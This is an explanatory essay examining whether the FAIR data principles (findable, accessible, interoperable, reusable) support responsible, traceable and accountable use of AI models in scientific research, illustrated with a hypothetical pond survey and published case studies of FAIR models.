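# Do the FAIR data principles support the responsible use of AI models in scientific research?

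## What the FAIR principles require and what responsible use of AI would require

The FAIR principles are fifteen guidelines for managing research data so that other people and their software can find and use it. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Researchers, publishers, funders and companies began drafting the principles at a workshop in Leiden in 2014 and published them in *Scientific Data* in March 2016. *Cloudy, increasingly FAIR* (Mons, Neylon and colleagues, 2017) reports that the G20 countries endorsed them by name in 2016.

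The fifteen FAIR guidelines do not mention AI models, but many people who build computing systems for research now treat them as a way to keep AI in science under control. *AI4EOSC* (2025), which describes a European cloud platform for scientific AI, presents them as a means of achieving transparent, reproducible and trustworthy models. *PhenoIntel* (2026), which describes a web application for analysing plant traits, calls FAIR a governance framework that people increasingly apply to AI outputs as well as data. Whether guidelines for data management can serve these purposes depends on what they require and on what responsible use of a model would involve.

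### The problem in 2016

The FAIR principles arose from a complaint that much research data could be used by hardly anyone except the people who produced it. Some fields had well-maintained specialist archives, such as the Protein Data Bank for molecular structures. But much of the data from ordinary laboratory work fitted none of these archives and went into general repositories, which accepted almost any format and required little description. In *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016) imagine a researcher who wants to compare data on gene activity in an infectious organism with other people's data. The researcher has to work out where to search, whether the repositories record species, tissue and experimental conditions, whether the files will open and merge with the researcher's own, who must give permission,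 and whom to cite. This often took specialists weeks or months, which the paper attributes to careless data management rather than a lack of technology.

The FAIR principles prioritise use by machines because modern science produces too much data for people to work through file by file. A person can often guess what a badly labelled file means from its layout or accompanying notes, but researchers need software to work at this scale. The principles therefore aim to make data machine-actionable, so that software can handle a data object it has not encountered before. The software should be able to identify the object's type, determine whether it suits the task and whether the licence and consent terms permit its use, and then take appropriate action. Wilkinson and colleagues described machine-actionability as a continuum and acknowledged that data may rarely be fully machine-actionable.

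AI agents have since become much better at reading untidy notes. *From FAIR to AI-FAIR* (Campolongo, Sokol and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to gather a dataset's documentation and rate it against a checklist. But an agent cannot recover a fact that nobody wrote down, so the case for good records still holds, even though it was first made for older software.

### The fifteen requirements, applied to one small dataset

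A biologist might spend three summers visiting twelve ponds to measure the temperature and count frogs, then save the data on a laptop in a 900-row spreadsheet named "ponds_final2".

The first four FAIR requirements concern findability. The data and its metadata (its structured description) each need a globally unique and persistent identifier, such as a DOI (F1). The metadata must be rich enough that someone searching for amphibian counts in that region would find the data (F2). It must also include the data's identifier (F3), because the two are often stored separately and a spreadsheet has no natural place for a link to its metadata. Both must appear in a searchable index (F4). The file on the laptop meets none of these requirements. Depositing it in a repository such as Dataverse meets most of them, because the repository issues the identifier and indexes the metadata.

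Accessibility requires that software can retrieve the data or its record through the identifier, using a standard protocol (A1). The protocol must be open, free and available for anyone to implement (A1.1), as the web's protocol is, and must allow for checks on identity and permission where necessary (A1.2). If two of the ponds hold a rare species that collectors would steal, the biologist can require people to apply for the exact locations and still satisfy A1.2. *FAIR Principles*, a guide to all fifteen principles by Jacobsen, de Miranda Azevedo and colleagues, including several of the original authors, even accepts spoken requests to the data holder for highly sensitive material, provided that the procedure is explicit. Metadata should also remain available after the data has gone (A2).

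Interoperability is the hardest group of principles to satisfy, as the pond file's "temp" column shows. Jacobsen and colleagues give nearly the same example: software that finds "temperature" in two files cannot tell weather readings from body temperatures. To prevent this, the principles call for data and metadata in a formal, shared language (I1), with terms from vocabularies that are themselves FAIR (I2). The biologist would link the column to a published definition of water temperature, with its unit, and the frogs to an established list of species names. References to other data should also state the specific relationship (I3), such as "earlier version of this file" rather than just "see also".

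The first reusability principle (R1) requires data to be described with many accurate and relevant attributes. This resembles F2, but while F2 helps a stranger find the pond data, R1 helps the stranger decide whether the data suit the job, which might depend on the time of day of each visit or how the biologist counted in heavy rain. R1's three more specific requirements are a clear licence (R1.1), detailed provenance (R1.2) and conformity with the standards of the field (R1.3). An ecologist could meet R1.3 by using Ecological Metadata Language.

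### Licence, provenance and the record that outlives the data

Suppose the biologist uploads the file and leaves the licence field blank. According to Jacobsen and colleagues, a missing licence creates legal uncertainty, which deters reuse and in many cases legally prevents it. Many people would nonetheless take the blank for permission. A licence that software cannot find is no more useful than a missing one. GO FAIR's *R1.1*, a short guide from an initiative that promotes the principles, calls this issue legal interoperability and predicts that it will become more important as automated searches take licences into account. AI makes the problem larger because a training set may merge hundreds of sources, and combining restrictive licences can rule out any use of the whole set. When Jacobsen and colleagues wrote in 2020, metadata had no settled way to show whether a licence covered the data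 or only the description.

Provenance is the requirement most obviously relevant to AI. It covers how, why and by whom the data were created, under what conditions and from what starting material. It also includes funding, ownership, credit and any later filtering or cleaning. NFDI4Culture's *R1.2 (Meta)data are associated with detailed provenance*, guidance from a German consortium for cultural data, adds the reliability of the data. In the pond file, provenance would include a note that the thermometer at pond 7 broke in the second summer and the biologist filled the gap with readings from pond 8. Anyone who trains a model on the file without knowing this will treat the copied readings as measurements from pond 7, because the substitution can't be detected from the numbers alone. Jacobsen and colleagues leave each research community to decide how much detail counts as "detailed".

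A2 requires a dataset's metadata to stay accessible after the data is gone. Keeping a full dataset usable indefinitely is expensive because formats and software change, and repositories sometimes have to withdraw data because of restrictions discovered only after publication. NFDI4Culture's *Metadata should be accessible, even when the data is no longer available* gives both reasons and notes that keeping the metadata takes far less effort. The Research Data Alliance (RDA), an international body that works on data sharing, made the requirement something an assessor can check. RDA's *Metadata is guaranteed to remain available after data is no longer available* (2020) adds that the surviving record should, if possible, include the reason for the loss. If a landowner objects and the repository takes down the pond file, a model trained on it may circulate for years, and the record may then be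 the only way to learn what went into that model. The record is still a poor substitute for the data, because nobody can retrain a model from a description.

### What FAIR does not mean

FAIR data do not have to be open, though people often assume they do. Mons and colleagues, several of whom helped to write the principles, say the A stands for "accessible under well defined conditions", and they list privacy, national security and competitiveness as legitimate reasons for keeping data closed. The data's owner decides whether to open them. Patient records that never leave the hospital can still be highly FAIR if they have a rich public description and clear rules for requesting access. A spreadsheet that anyone can download but nobody can interpret is barely FAIR, even though it is open. The confusion is understandable, since Mons and colleagues also write that FAIRness reaches its maximum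 when data are open.

The acronym also confuses people who come from machine learning, where "fairness" usually concerns whether a model treats groups of people differently, for instance by sex or race. None of the fifteen FAIR requirements concerns this kind of fairness, and a collection of skin photographs almost entirely from pale-skinned patients could meet them all. A good description of the collection would reveal the imbalance but not correct it. The principles also do not cover the rights of the communities that data describe, which the separate CARE principles for Indigenous data address. *Designing FAIR Workflows at OLCF* (2025), a report from the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lists CARE among other similar-sounding names, including TRUST, "Fair-code" and several unrelated sets of "SHARE" principles.

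Datasets can also be FAIR to different degrees. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that the principles are not a standard and that data providers may follow them "in any combination and incrementally". Mons and colleagues sketch the stages. The lowest is a file with no identifier, perhaps attached to an article by an unstable link, and they judged that more than 80 per cent of datasets were in effect unavailable for reuse in this way. The next is a file with a persistent identifier, followed by one with good metadata. At the stage after that, software can process the data themselves, whether access is restricted or open, and at the highest stage the data connect to other FAIR data. A reader who is told that data are FAIR therefore learns very little without knowing which requirements the data meet and how fully, which automated FAIR scores are meant to show.

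The principles set no standard for the truth or quality of data. R1 comes closest with the word "accurate", which refers to the description of the data. If the biologist's thermometers read two degrees too high for all three summers, the file could still meet all fifteen requirements. Good provenance would at least include the make of thermometer and the date of its last calibration, so a reader who suspected an error would have something to check. Community standards under R1.3 can help a little more, since many specify the minimum information needed to assess how the data were collected, but someone still has to make that assessment. Mons and colleagues thought it too burdensome for reviewers to check the quality of data at first publication, and looked to users to annotate the data over the years.

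### From dataset to model

Suppose a second research group downloads the pond file to build a model that predicts frog numbers from water temperature. They choose a version of the file, clean it, perhaps merge it with other surveys, and split the rows into training and test sets. They write training code, which runs with particular settings on particular versions of other people's software. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that anyone needs to run the model. A third group then downloads the weights, feeds in temperatures from a different county, and publishes an estimate of that county's frog population. The estimate is several steps removed from the original spreadsheet, which most readers of the third group's paper will never see.

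*Ten simple rules for navigating AI in science* (Crilly, Malivert and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to share the code, the weights and, where feasible, the training data. An outsider can use the weights to repeat the model's predictions without retraining it, but also needs the data and the code to check how the model came to make them. A FAIR pond file on its own provides only the data.

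Campolongo and colleagues, who work on ecological data, report that provenance often degrades or is lost each time data moves, from collector to aggregator and from aggregator to model. This raises the risk of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training and inflates its measured performance. When the sources of merged collections are no longer recorded, the same record can end up in both the training and test data without anyone noticing. Researchers then have to find the duplicates with laborious methods such as perceptual hashing, which detects near-identical images by comparing compact fingerprints of their content.

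Wilkinson and colleagues meant the principles to cover algorithms, tools and workflows from the start. But Huerta, Blaiszik and colleagues (2023) explain in *FAIR for AI* that the principles were written with data in mind, so others had to reinterpret them for everything else. Barker, Chue Hong and colleagues (2022) set out a version for software, known as FAIR4RS, in *Introducing the FAIR Principles for research software*. Because software runs, consists of many parts and keeps changing, FAIR4RS requires separate identifiers for components and for successive versions, and it counts software as reusable only if people can both execute and modify it. *CODE beyond FAIR* finds this adaptation inadequate, arguing that treating source code as just another kind of data misses what matters about it.

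In *Applying the FAIR Principles to computational workflows*, Sean Wilkinson (not the Mark Wilkinson of 2016), Aloqalaa and colleagues (2024) extended the principles to workflows, the pipelines that carry data through a series of programs. After months of debate about whether workflows needed new principles, they decided to combine those for data and software. They distinguish the workflow, which is the recipe, from the workflow run, which is one execution of it with particular inputs, outputs and logs. This distinction suits AI because training a model is a run, and two runs of the same workflow can produce different weights. Their principles require provenance for both the workflow and its products. On paper, these principles come closest to covering the whole chain from ponds to published estimate, although researchers have also proposed FAIR definitions for AI models themselves.

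### Six tests of responsible deployment

Responsible deployment here means putting a model to use in research in a way that passes six tests.

| Test | What it asks | In the pond example |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | Can someone follow a result back to the model, code and data behind it? | Which version of the pond file went into training, and with which repairs? |
| Accountable | Does an identifiable person or institution answer for the model and its use? | Who has to correct the county estimate if it is wrong? |
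| Reproducible | Can independent people reach the results and conclusions from the shared materials and documentation? | Does another group that retrains the model find the same error rate? |
| Valid for its purpose | Are the results true of the thing the model is meant to describe? | Do the predictions match the frogs in ponds that the model has never met? |
| Lawful | Do licences, consent and the law permit this use? | Did the landowners agree to it? |
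| Acceptably safe | Are the likely harms small enough for the use to go ahead? | Could the output lead thieves to the rare species? |

Some of the fifteen requirements are relevant to some of these tests. For example, provenance is relevant to traceability, and the licence to lawfulness. None of the requirements concerns whether a use is safe. They address accountability only in part, because a provenance record can include the name of the person who trained the model, but it takes a journal, an employer or a court to hold that person accountable. In *The Human Guarantee*, an open letter by early-career geoscientists, Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) place the responsibility on whoever signs the paper, whether or not AI helped to produce it.

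Reproducibility and validity are the two requirements that people most often confuse. Suppose the second group divided its 900 rows at random into training and test sets. Readings from the same pond in neighbouring weeks then fell in both sets, and the model could score well by recognising individual ponds while learning almost nothing about temperature and frogs. The group publishes an accuracy of 94 per cent, and an outsider with the same data, code and settings gets the same figure. The result is reproducible, but it is false as a claim about ponds elsewhere. Because the group shared everything, the outsider can inspect the split and find the leak, but only if they think to look. Conversely, a model whose makers lost the training data may predict frogs well, though nobody can confirm how it came to do so.

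Zaccagnino and colleagues make the same point about code, which can run without error and still establish nothing about the Earth. In their example from seismology, a model may assign very high confidence to the time an earthquake's waves reached a station. The earthquake location that researchers calculate from that time may still be poor, because it also depends on the layout of the stations and on assumptions about the rock between them and the earthquake.

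### Three claims about FAIR and AI

Statements in favour of FAIR as a support for responsible AI tend to mix three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that FAIR records make responsible use easier. *Designing FAIR Workflows at OLCF* makes this kind of claim when it says the principles play an important role in "facilitating reproducibility". Working examples can support the claim if they show that a record let someone trace, check or rerun something they otherwise couldn't have.

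A stronger claim is that following the FAIR principles measurably improves outcomes. Huerta and colleagues come close to it when they predict that FAIR research practices will streamline the creation of trustworthy, reliable and reproducible AI applications. Examples are not enough to support this claim. It would take a comparison showing that models with good records are more reproducible or less often wrong than models with poor ones. Even that result could arise because careful laboratories both keep good records and build good models.

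The strongest of the three claims is that adhering to the FAIR principles is a sufficient safeguard. Few people say this outright, though describing FAIR as a governance framework suggests it. In addition to keeping records, the *PhenoIntel* application runs its statistical code in a sealed environment with no network access, a precaution that is not among the fifteen FAIR requirements. Campolongo and colleagues call the principles necessary but not sufficient for AI-ready science. This claim is the easiest of the three to refute, since a single well-documented model that misled its users or did harm would be strong evidence against it.

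## The argument that good data records make AI models accountable

People who recommend the FAIR principles for AI often mention traceability and accountability together, as if one automatically brought the other. Written out in full, their argument has six steps:

1. Every version of a dataset, and every model, has its own persistent identifier.
2. Each model's provenance record gives the identifiers of the data and code behind it, and each paper gives the identifier of the model it used.
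3. Each dataset has a licence that states what people may do with it.
4. Therefore anyone can trace a published result back to its data, trace the data forward to every result that depends on them, and check whether the terms allowed the use.
5. Anyone who can trace a result can hold somebody to account for it.
6. Therefore good data records make the people who build and use AI models accountable.

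The first three steps rely on FAIR requirements for identifiers (F1), provenance and specific links (R1.2 and I3), and licences (R1.1). But step 2 requires more than FAIR data, because even a perfect record for the pond file can't show which models people will train on it later. The modellers have to record the file's identifier, and anyone who publishes work that uses the model has to record the model's identifier. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026), an assessment of a particle physics experiment at Jefferson Lab in the United States, treats a scientific result as dependent on its data, calibration records, software and documentation, and on the relationships among them.

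Step 4 describes traceability, which *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) links to the F and the R in FAIR. On the survey's scale, highly traceable data have complete metadata, change logs and version records. Images scraped from the web without a note of their source rank lowest.

Step 5 has official support. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of a set of intergovernmental AI principles, makes developers and operators accountable for the proper functioning of their systems. To this end, it calls for them to ensure the traceability of datasets, processes and decisions, so that they can analyse outputs and respond to inquiries. This is more cautious than step 5 because it does not specify who will inquire.

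### A withdrawn dataset, with and without a missing link

Suppose a national pond survey adds the biologist's 900 rows to its dataset, for a total of 9,000. Its curators publish three versions, then discover that 300 temperatures in version 2 are in Fahrenheit, although the column is labelled Celsius. They withdraw version 2, but the repository keeps that version's metadata and adds the reason for the withdrawal.

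By then ten models depend on the survey, and 31 papers use those models. Four research groups trained models A, B, C and D on version 2. A fifth group made model E by training model B further, without opening the survey. The other five models come from versions 1 and 3, which don't contain the error.

| Model | What it was built from | Papers that use it | Found if every link is recorded | Found if B's record omits the version |
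|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Survey, version 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Survey, version 2 | 4 | Yes | No |
| C | Survey, version 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| D | Survey, version 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| E | Model B | 2 | Yes | No |
| Papers found | | 12 in all | 12 | 6 |

With complete records, a search that starts from version 2 and follows the links forward finds five models and 12 papers. The researchers who wrote the other 19 papers don't have to do anything. Without any links, the curators would have to write to the researchers for all 31. If version 2 had also barred commercial use, the curators could use the same search to check whether a company had built one of the five models.

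The search produces a list of work to recheck, and some of it may be fine. The 300 bad rows might barely affect a model of the whole country but ruin a model of the county they came from. To find out, each group has to retrain its model on corrected data and compare the results. Retraining takes minutes for a small frog model, but for a large language model it may cost too much to repeat whenever someone withdraws a file. A provenance record can't replace this work, because it shows which data went into a model but not how each row affected it. The Netherlands eScience Center's *Could AI be (in) FAIR?* says that even the developers of language models cannot trace how particular samples affected the weights.

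Suppose the makers of model B recorded only the identifier of the survey as a whole, which always leads to the newest version. The search from version 2 then misses model B, and therefore model E. It finds three models and only six of the 12 papers. The curators get no warning, because a list of six papers looks as complete as a list of 12. Model B's record also looks tidy, with a persistent identifier that works. (Some real training sets have no recorded origin at all.) A suspicious curator could search for every model that cites the survey without a version, then ask model B's makers for a checksum of their training file. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever the contents do.

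*From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a real failure of this kind in commercial software. A company's automated system approved an AI product for release based on fourteen evidence records, and the field identifying what had been tested was empty in all of them. The one identifier that remained was the same for two different releases. The system's own checks missed the problem, and an outside tool found it. Azarang distinguishes labels, which people maintain by convention and which can stop matching the thing they name, from checksums, which can't. The paper also reports a survey of 47 software and AI platforms, none of which recorded by default a checksum-based identity for a model together with its instructions, tools and settings. Sixteen of the 27 platforms for serving models and running agents did record version numbers by default.

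The fifteen FAIR requirements do not mention checksums, so a record can satisfy F1 and still have model B's fault. Campolongo and colleagues say that provenance metadata for AI should include checksums, as well as the software and computing environment used for processing.

### What the ethics frameworks ask for

If FAIR records can make models traceable, they might provide something that statements of AI ethics require but rarely describe. Papadiamantis, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *FAIR data principles and AI ethics*, a six-page peer-reviewed comment published in the journal *FAIR Connect* in December 2025. They compared the FAIR principles, and the versions for software and workflows, with the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI, the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, *Ethically Aligned Design* from the engineering association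 IEEE, Singapore's governance framework, the Montreal and Toronto declarations, and the Beijing AI Principles.

Accounts of the study cover the same documents but differ on whether to count them as eight frameworks or nine. The conference abstract, also called *FAIR data principles and AI ethics*, counts eight because it treats the OECD and G20 principles as one framework. *FAIR Data Principles & AI Ethics*, a summary by NovaMechanics, a company that employs some of the authors, counts nine because it lists the G20 principles separately.

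Papadiamantis and colleagues rated how well each framework aligned with each principle and sub-principle as strong, moderate, partial, implicit or weak. The rating depended on whether the framework referred to specific mechanisms, such as persistent identifiers, metadata schemas, shared vocabularies, licences or provenance tracking. They found good agreement on general aims, especially documentation, lawful access and provenance. Alignment was strongest for data, weaker for software and weakest for workflows. The weaker alignment on workflows is a problem for the accountability argument, because training a model is a workflow run, and the record of that run links the dataset to the model.

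They also found large gaps. Most of the frameworks do not mention:

- persistent identifiers
- machine-readable metadata
- open protocols that can check a user's identity and permissions
- specific links between objects, or shared vocabularies
- clear licences
- provenance for the running of workflows and models

None of the frameworks refers to FAIR directly. Papadiamantis and colleagues recommend keeping the ethical aims and adding FAIR mechanisms to serve them. For example, persistent identifiers would support traceability, and provenance records would support reproducibility. The company's summary lists seven such additions, including lasting metadata and standard codes for licences.

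This comparison can help someone turn an ethics policy into a data management plan. But it covers only documents, so it doesn't show whether laboratories that endorse the nine frameworks keep better records. The ratings are also the team's own qualitative judgements, and some of its members work for a company that promotes its own FAIR infrastructure on the page that summarises the study. That doesn't make the ratings wrong, but it is a reason for a second team to repeat them.

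Accountability is particularly hard to assess by comparing texts because the word has two meanings. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a standard of good conduct, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call a person or organisation to account. The mapping can show that two documents value the same virtue, but not whether any mechanism exists, which depends on institutions.

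### Who has to answer, and to whom

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens traces the word "accountability" to record-keeping in 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to report what they owned for the Domesday Books. The landowners also had to swear loyalty to the king, so the record came with an obligation.

Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wrote that article in 2007 about the European Union, and researchers who study algorithms have since borrowed its definition. The article defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor may be a person or an organisation, and the forum may be a court, an auditor, a manager or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences,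 whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from volunteering information.

Suppose the curators of the pond survey have complete records and tell the makers of model B that four papers need rechecking, but the makers never reply. The records make the result traceable, but nobody has answered for it. Accountability would require somebody, perhaps a journal editor, who could ask whether the group had retrained the model, judge the reply, and correct or retract the papers. The editor would need the curators' list to do this. Bovens likewise calls open government an important prerequisite for accountability but not sufficient for it, because information can be open without any particular forum examining it.

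Step 5 of the argument is therefore false as it stands. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more accurate version, in which accountability requires identifiable actors, ways to question them and possible consequences, and records support all three. The NovaMechanics summary, for example, offers licence codes as a tool for accountability. The codes let software read the terms, but people who break those terms are held accountable only if a rights holder or an institution pursues them.

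Bovens's definition still gives defenders of FAIR some support, because it allows for many kinds of forum and consequence. The obligation can be informal, and so can the penalty, such as damage to a reputation. The forum need not impose the penalty itself. Many audit offices, for example, expose waste and leave enforcement to parliament. Science already has journals, universities, funders and professional associations that can act as forums. If an editor is willing to correct the affected papers but doesn't know which ones they are, better records may be all that is missing. Better records will help much less when a model's makers have left research and their university has lost interest.

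Evidence from outside science suggests that organisations can keep many records that outsiders rarely question. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, in sectors such as commerce and finance. Of the respondents, 87 per cent said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, and 74 per cent said it kept records to monitor or improve performance. Only 11 per cent had received queries or challenges about their records from outside organisations. Some of the others may have received none because nothing had gone wrong.

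The survey also offers some support for the idea that keeping records changes behaviour without any outside forum. Fifty-eight of the 100 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. Some described colleagues who became more careful. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade it, and one described people changing information in bulk to meet their targets and then changing it back after the audit. These are self-reports from an online panel, so the percentages are rough. They also concern companies, where the forum is often the employer.

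A forum can also prompt developers to keep good records. Azarang notes that auditing standards treat undocumented work as work not done, and argues that a release process should be able to refuse a product when a required link is missing. An editor could apply the same rule and reject any paper whose model record lacks a dataset version. The makers of model B would probably have filled in the field quickly under that rule. Accountability would then have produced the good record, which is the reverse of what the argument claims. Some laws now require developers to keep records for similar reasons.

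### FAIR as a mechanical task and as a precondition

Di Donato and Provost (2025), of Italy's National Research Council, make a different criticism of the principles in *Why isn't FAIR enough?*, which covers European research data in general and does not discuss AI models. They argue that FAIR has had less impact than expected for the money spent, including about 300 million euros for projects connected with the European Open Science Cloud. They say that researchers see FAIR as one more mechanical task, and that following the principles does not ensure quality. They attribute these problems to the principles leaving out the values that research should serve and the communities it should benefit.

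The complaint about mechanical compliance fits model B rather well. Di Donato and Provost note that repositories such as Zenodo make compliance with some FAIR rules almost automatic, but acknowledge that depositing a file in one does not achieve full compliance. Automation helps because few researchers would do the work by hand. But a form can't detect that the identifier in its "training data" field refers to the whole survey rather than to version 2, which the group used, so someone has to care whether the entry is right.

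Their evidence for low impact is weaker than their diagnosis. They say that researchers' perception of FAIR as bureaucracy "may" explain why people reuse so little data, but they also say that nobody can estimate how much data is reused. If so, it is difficult to establish whether the FAIR principles have worked or failed. Their proposed remedy also comes from comparing documents. They match the CARE principles against UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on open science and conclude that the recommendation already contains the missing values. They do not want to abandon FAIR, and they end by calling data management that follows it the foundation of a new research culture.

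*Building trust in the integration of artificial intelligence into chemical risk assessment* (Gant, Boxall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that ECETOC, a European chemical safety organisation, held in October 2024. Its 23 authors include regulators, academics and employees of Bayer, Shell and ExxonMobil. They call FAIR data a prerequisite for "transparent, reliable, and unbiased AI systems". They want every model linked to the datasets behind it, and labels that separate experimental data from AI-generated data. They add that trustworthy AI also needs governance beyond data, to deal with problems such as deliberate manipulation of a model and the decline in quality when models train on other models' output.

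"Unbiased" is too strong, since even the unbalanced collection of skin photographs could be fully FAIR. Apart from that, Gant and colleagues and Di Donato and Provost agree that FAIR is not sufficient. The defenders can still argue that FAIR data are necessary, but this argument rests on the judgement of workshop participants, not on a comparison of models with and without such data. If FAIR data are said to be always necessary, a single counterexample is enough to disprove the claim, and there is one in mathematics.

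### Results that people can check directly

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

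None of the four grounds involves Claude's training data. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check that compiled all 175,187 files and showed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. People could therefore confirm the proof before they fully understood it. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers is a working draft, in which the central inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove.

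This works because the proof contains everything that makes it correct. A false step would fail the check wherever Claude got the idea. The good records that helped were records of the output. Alpöge published the files in a formal language that other people's software could read, and Rubinstein published the scripts for repeating the checks. Both practices are close to the FAIR principles for data. Claude's training records could still matter for other purposes, for instance if a mathematician suspected that the model had drawn on their unpublished work and wanted credit.

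An estimate of a county's frog population has no such internal check. Testing it directly would require a count of the frogs, and the group used a model because no count existed. Readers have to rely on the model's score on its test ponds, and they need the training record to check for data leakage. Zaccagnino and colleagues therefore ask researchers who use AI to provide validation tests, data and code, and, where relevant, model versions, settings, prompts and processing steps.

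People can sometimes check a model's predictions directly after it is published. If the group publishes its model in winter with a forecast for each pond, anyone can compare the forecasts with the spring counts, which cannot have been in the training data. Several years of accurate forecasts would make up for poor records of the training data, at least for similar ponds.

Chemical safety assessors can rarely check a model's prediction by experiment. Gant and colleagues describe AnimalGAN, a model that generates clinical test results for rats so that researchers can use fewer animals. Its developers trained it on data from 6,442 rats given 110 substances and evaluated it on 28 others. A user with a new chemical needs to know whether it resembles any of the 110, because predictions can become unreliable for substances unlike those in the training set. Nobody can ethically run an experiment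 on people to settle whether a chemical harms them, so an assessor has to rely on the model's evaluation results and on knowing which substances it was trained on.

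## Demonstrations and expert proposals for FAIR models and AI-ready data

A chemical safety assessor who wants to use someone else's model has to find the right version, get it to run and learn which substances it works for. *FAIR principles for AI models with a practical application* (Ravi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of a FAIR model on needs like these. The team, mainly from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, set a pass-or-fail condition for each of the four FAIR principles and tried to meet them all with its own model. Huerta and colleagues merged this definition with a similar one from particle physics.

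| Letter | What a trained model needs | In the frog example |
|---|---|---|
| Findable | A DOI that leads to the model, its metadata, instructions for running it and a small test set | The DOI leads to the weights and to readings from a few ponds for trying them out |
| Accessible | People and software can download the model or run it over a network, and its metadata outlive it | A user can download the model, or send in temperatures and get frog numbers back |
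| Interoperable | The model runs on different kinds of hardware and works with other software | A laptop and a supercomputer give the same estimates |
| Reusable | The model reproduces its stated performance and comes with measures that show whether it suits new data | The model warns users that it is unreliable for ponds above 25°C |

Some of these conditions for models go well beyond the fifteen requirements for data. Interoperability meant shared vocabularies and units for the pond file, but for a model it mostly means being able to run on different chips. The reusability condition also concerns validity, because it requires evidence of how the model performs on data unlike its training data.

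But the definition covers only inference, which means running a finished model. Huerta and colleagues explain that people who retrain a model on different hardware may have to change its settings, so they may not be able to reproduce it fully even when all the materials are published. A model can therefore meet all four FAIR principles even if nobody can repeat its training.

### One X-ray model on three kinds of hardware

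Ravi and colleagues tested their definition on high-energy diffraction microscopy, which uses X-rays to map the crystals inside a solid material. The X-rays leave bright spots called Bragg peaks on a detector, and software has to locate each one precisely. The data came from one gold sample and contained 69,347 usable peaks, each in an image of 11 by 11 pixels. The team published a training set and a validation set with DOIs, open licences, example notebooks and a checksum for every file, of the kind that could have identified model B's training data.

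The team made three versions of a neural network that locates the peaks:

- a baseline, which took about two hours to train on a graphics processor
- the same trained network, converted with Nvidia's TensorRT software to run faster
- a network with the same design, trained from scratch on a SambaNova machine, which uses a different kind of AI chip

All three went into DLHub, an online library of scientific models, each with its own DOI. DLHub stores each model in a container, a package that includes the other software the model needs. A user can call a model from a notebook, and a service called funcX runs it on ThetaGPU, a supercomputer at Argonne, and returns the predicted positions.

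The three versions agreed closely. For each, 95 per cent of the predicted positions were within 0.688 pixels of the true position, and the average error was about 0.21 pixels. Running the models through DLHub and funcX gave the same results as running them directly on the supercomputer. People who had not developed the system followed the notebook and reproduced the results without trouble. They needed their own computing time at Argonne, because only authorised users may run jobs on ThetaGPU.

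The accuracy figures are less certain than the agreement between versions. The team calculated them on 13,799 peaks, which the paper describes in one place as "taken from the training dataset" and elsewhere as a test set. If the first description is right, the model was tested on data it had been trained on (data leakage), and its errors on new peaks could be larger. Both files are public and have DOIs, so anyone can compare them to check which description is right.

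The condition for reusability is also only partly met. The team measures reliability as the distance between the predicted and true positions, so a user can calculate it only for peaks whose true positions are known. Someone with a new material usually wants the model because they don't know those positions. Each model comes with a sample of known peaks that shows whether the software is working, but all the peaks came from the same piece of gold.

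### Retraining a particle-physics model

In *FAIR AI Models in High Energy Physics*, Duarte, Li and colleagues (2023) went further and repeated the training of a model that another paper had described. Proton collisions at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, produce sprays of particles called jets. The model identifies jets that come from a Higgs boson decaying into two bottom quarks. It was trained on simulated collisions that CERN's CMS experiment had released as open data.

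Duarte and colleagues adapted their principles from those for research software and added the condition that a FAIR model must have FAIR training data. They also built a template for new projects. The modeller enters a name, a licence and the DOI of the input data, and the template creates the folders and a script that lists each step from download to evaluation. When the code is on GitHub and linked to the Zenodo repository, every new release receives its own DOI. A modeller who uses the template would be unlikely to forget to link the model to its data, but could still enter the wrong DOI.

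The team trained the model ten times with different random starting points, on a different graphics processor from the original. Average accuracy was 95.45 per cent, within the normal variation between runs of the original paper's 95.50 per cent. They then trained it on three computer systems, and its score for separating the two kinds of jet stayed between 0.9897 and 0.9908 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

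They also split the data into training and validation sets in three ways, one of them entirely random, and the results hardly changed. Random splitting, which misled the pond modellers, is safer here because each simulated collision is independent of the others. The template can record how a team split its data, but a subject expert has to judge whether the split was appropriate.

Small differences remained between runs. The model correctly classified 97.507 per cent of 1.8 million test jets in three software formats, but when the team ran the same test inside a container, one of the formats gave 97.569 per cent, a difference of about 1,100 jets. Duarte and colleagues allow for this by defining reproducibility as statistical agreement within a tolerance, because chips and software differ in how they order and round calculations. They call full reproducibility "a higher standard than FAIR"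 and say it may not always be possible.

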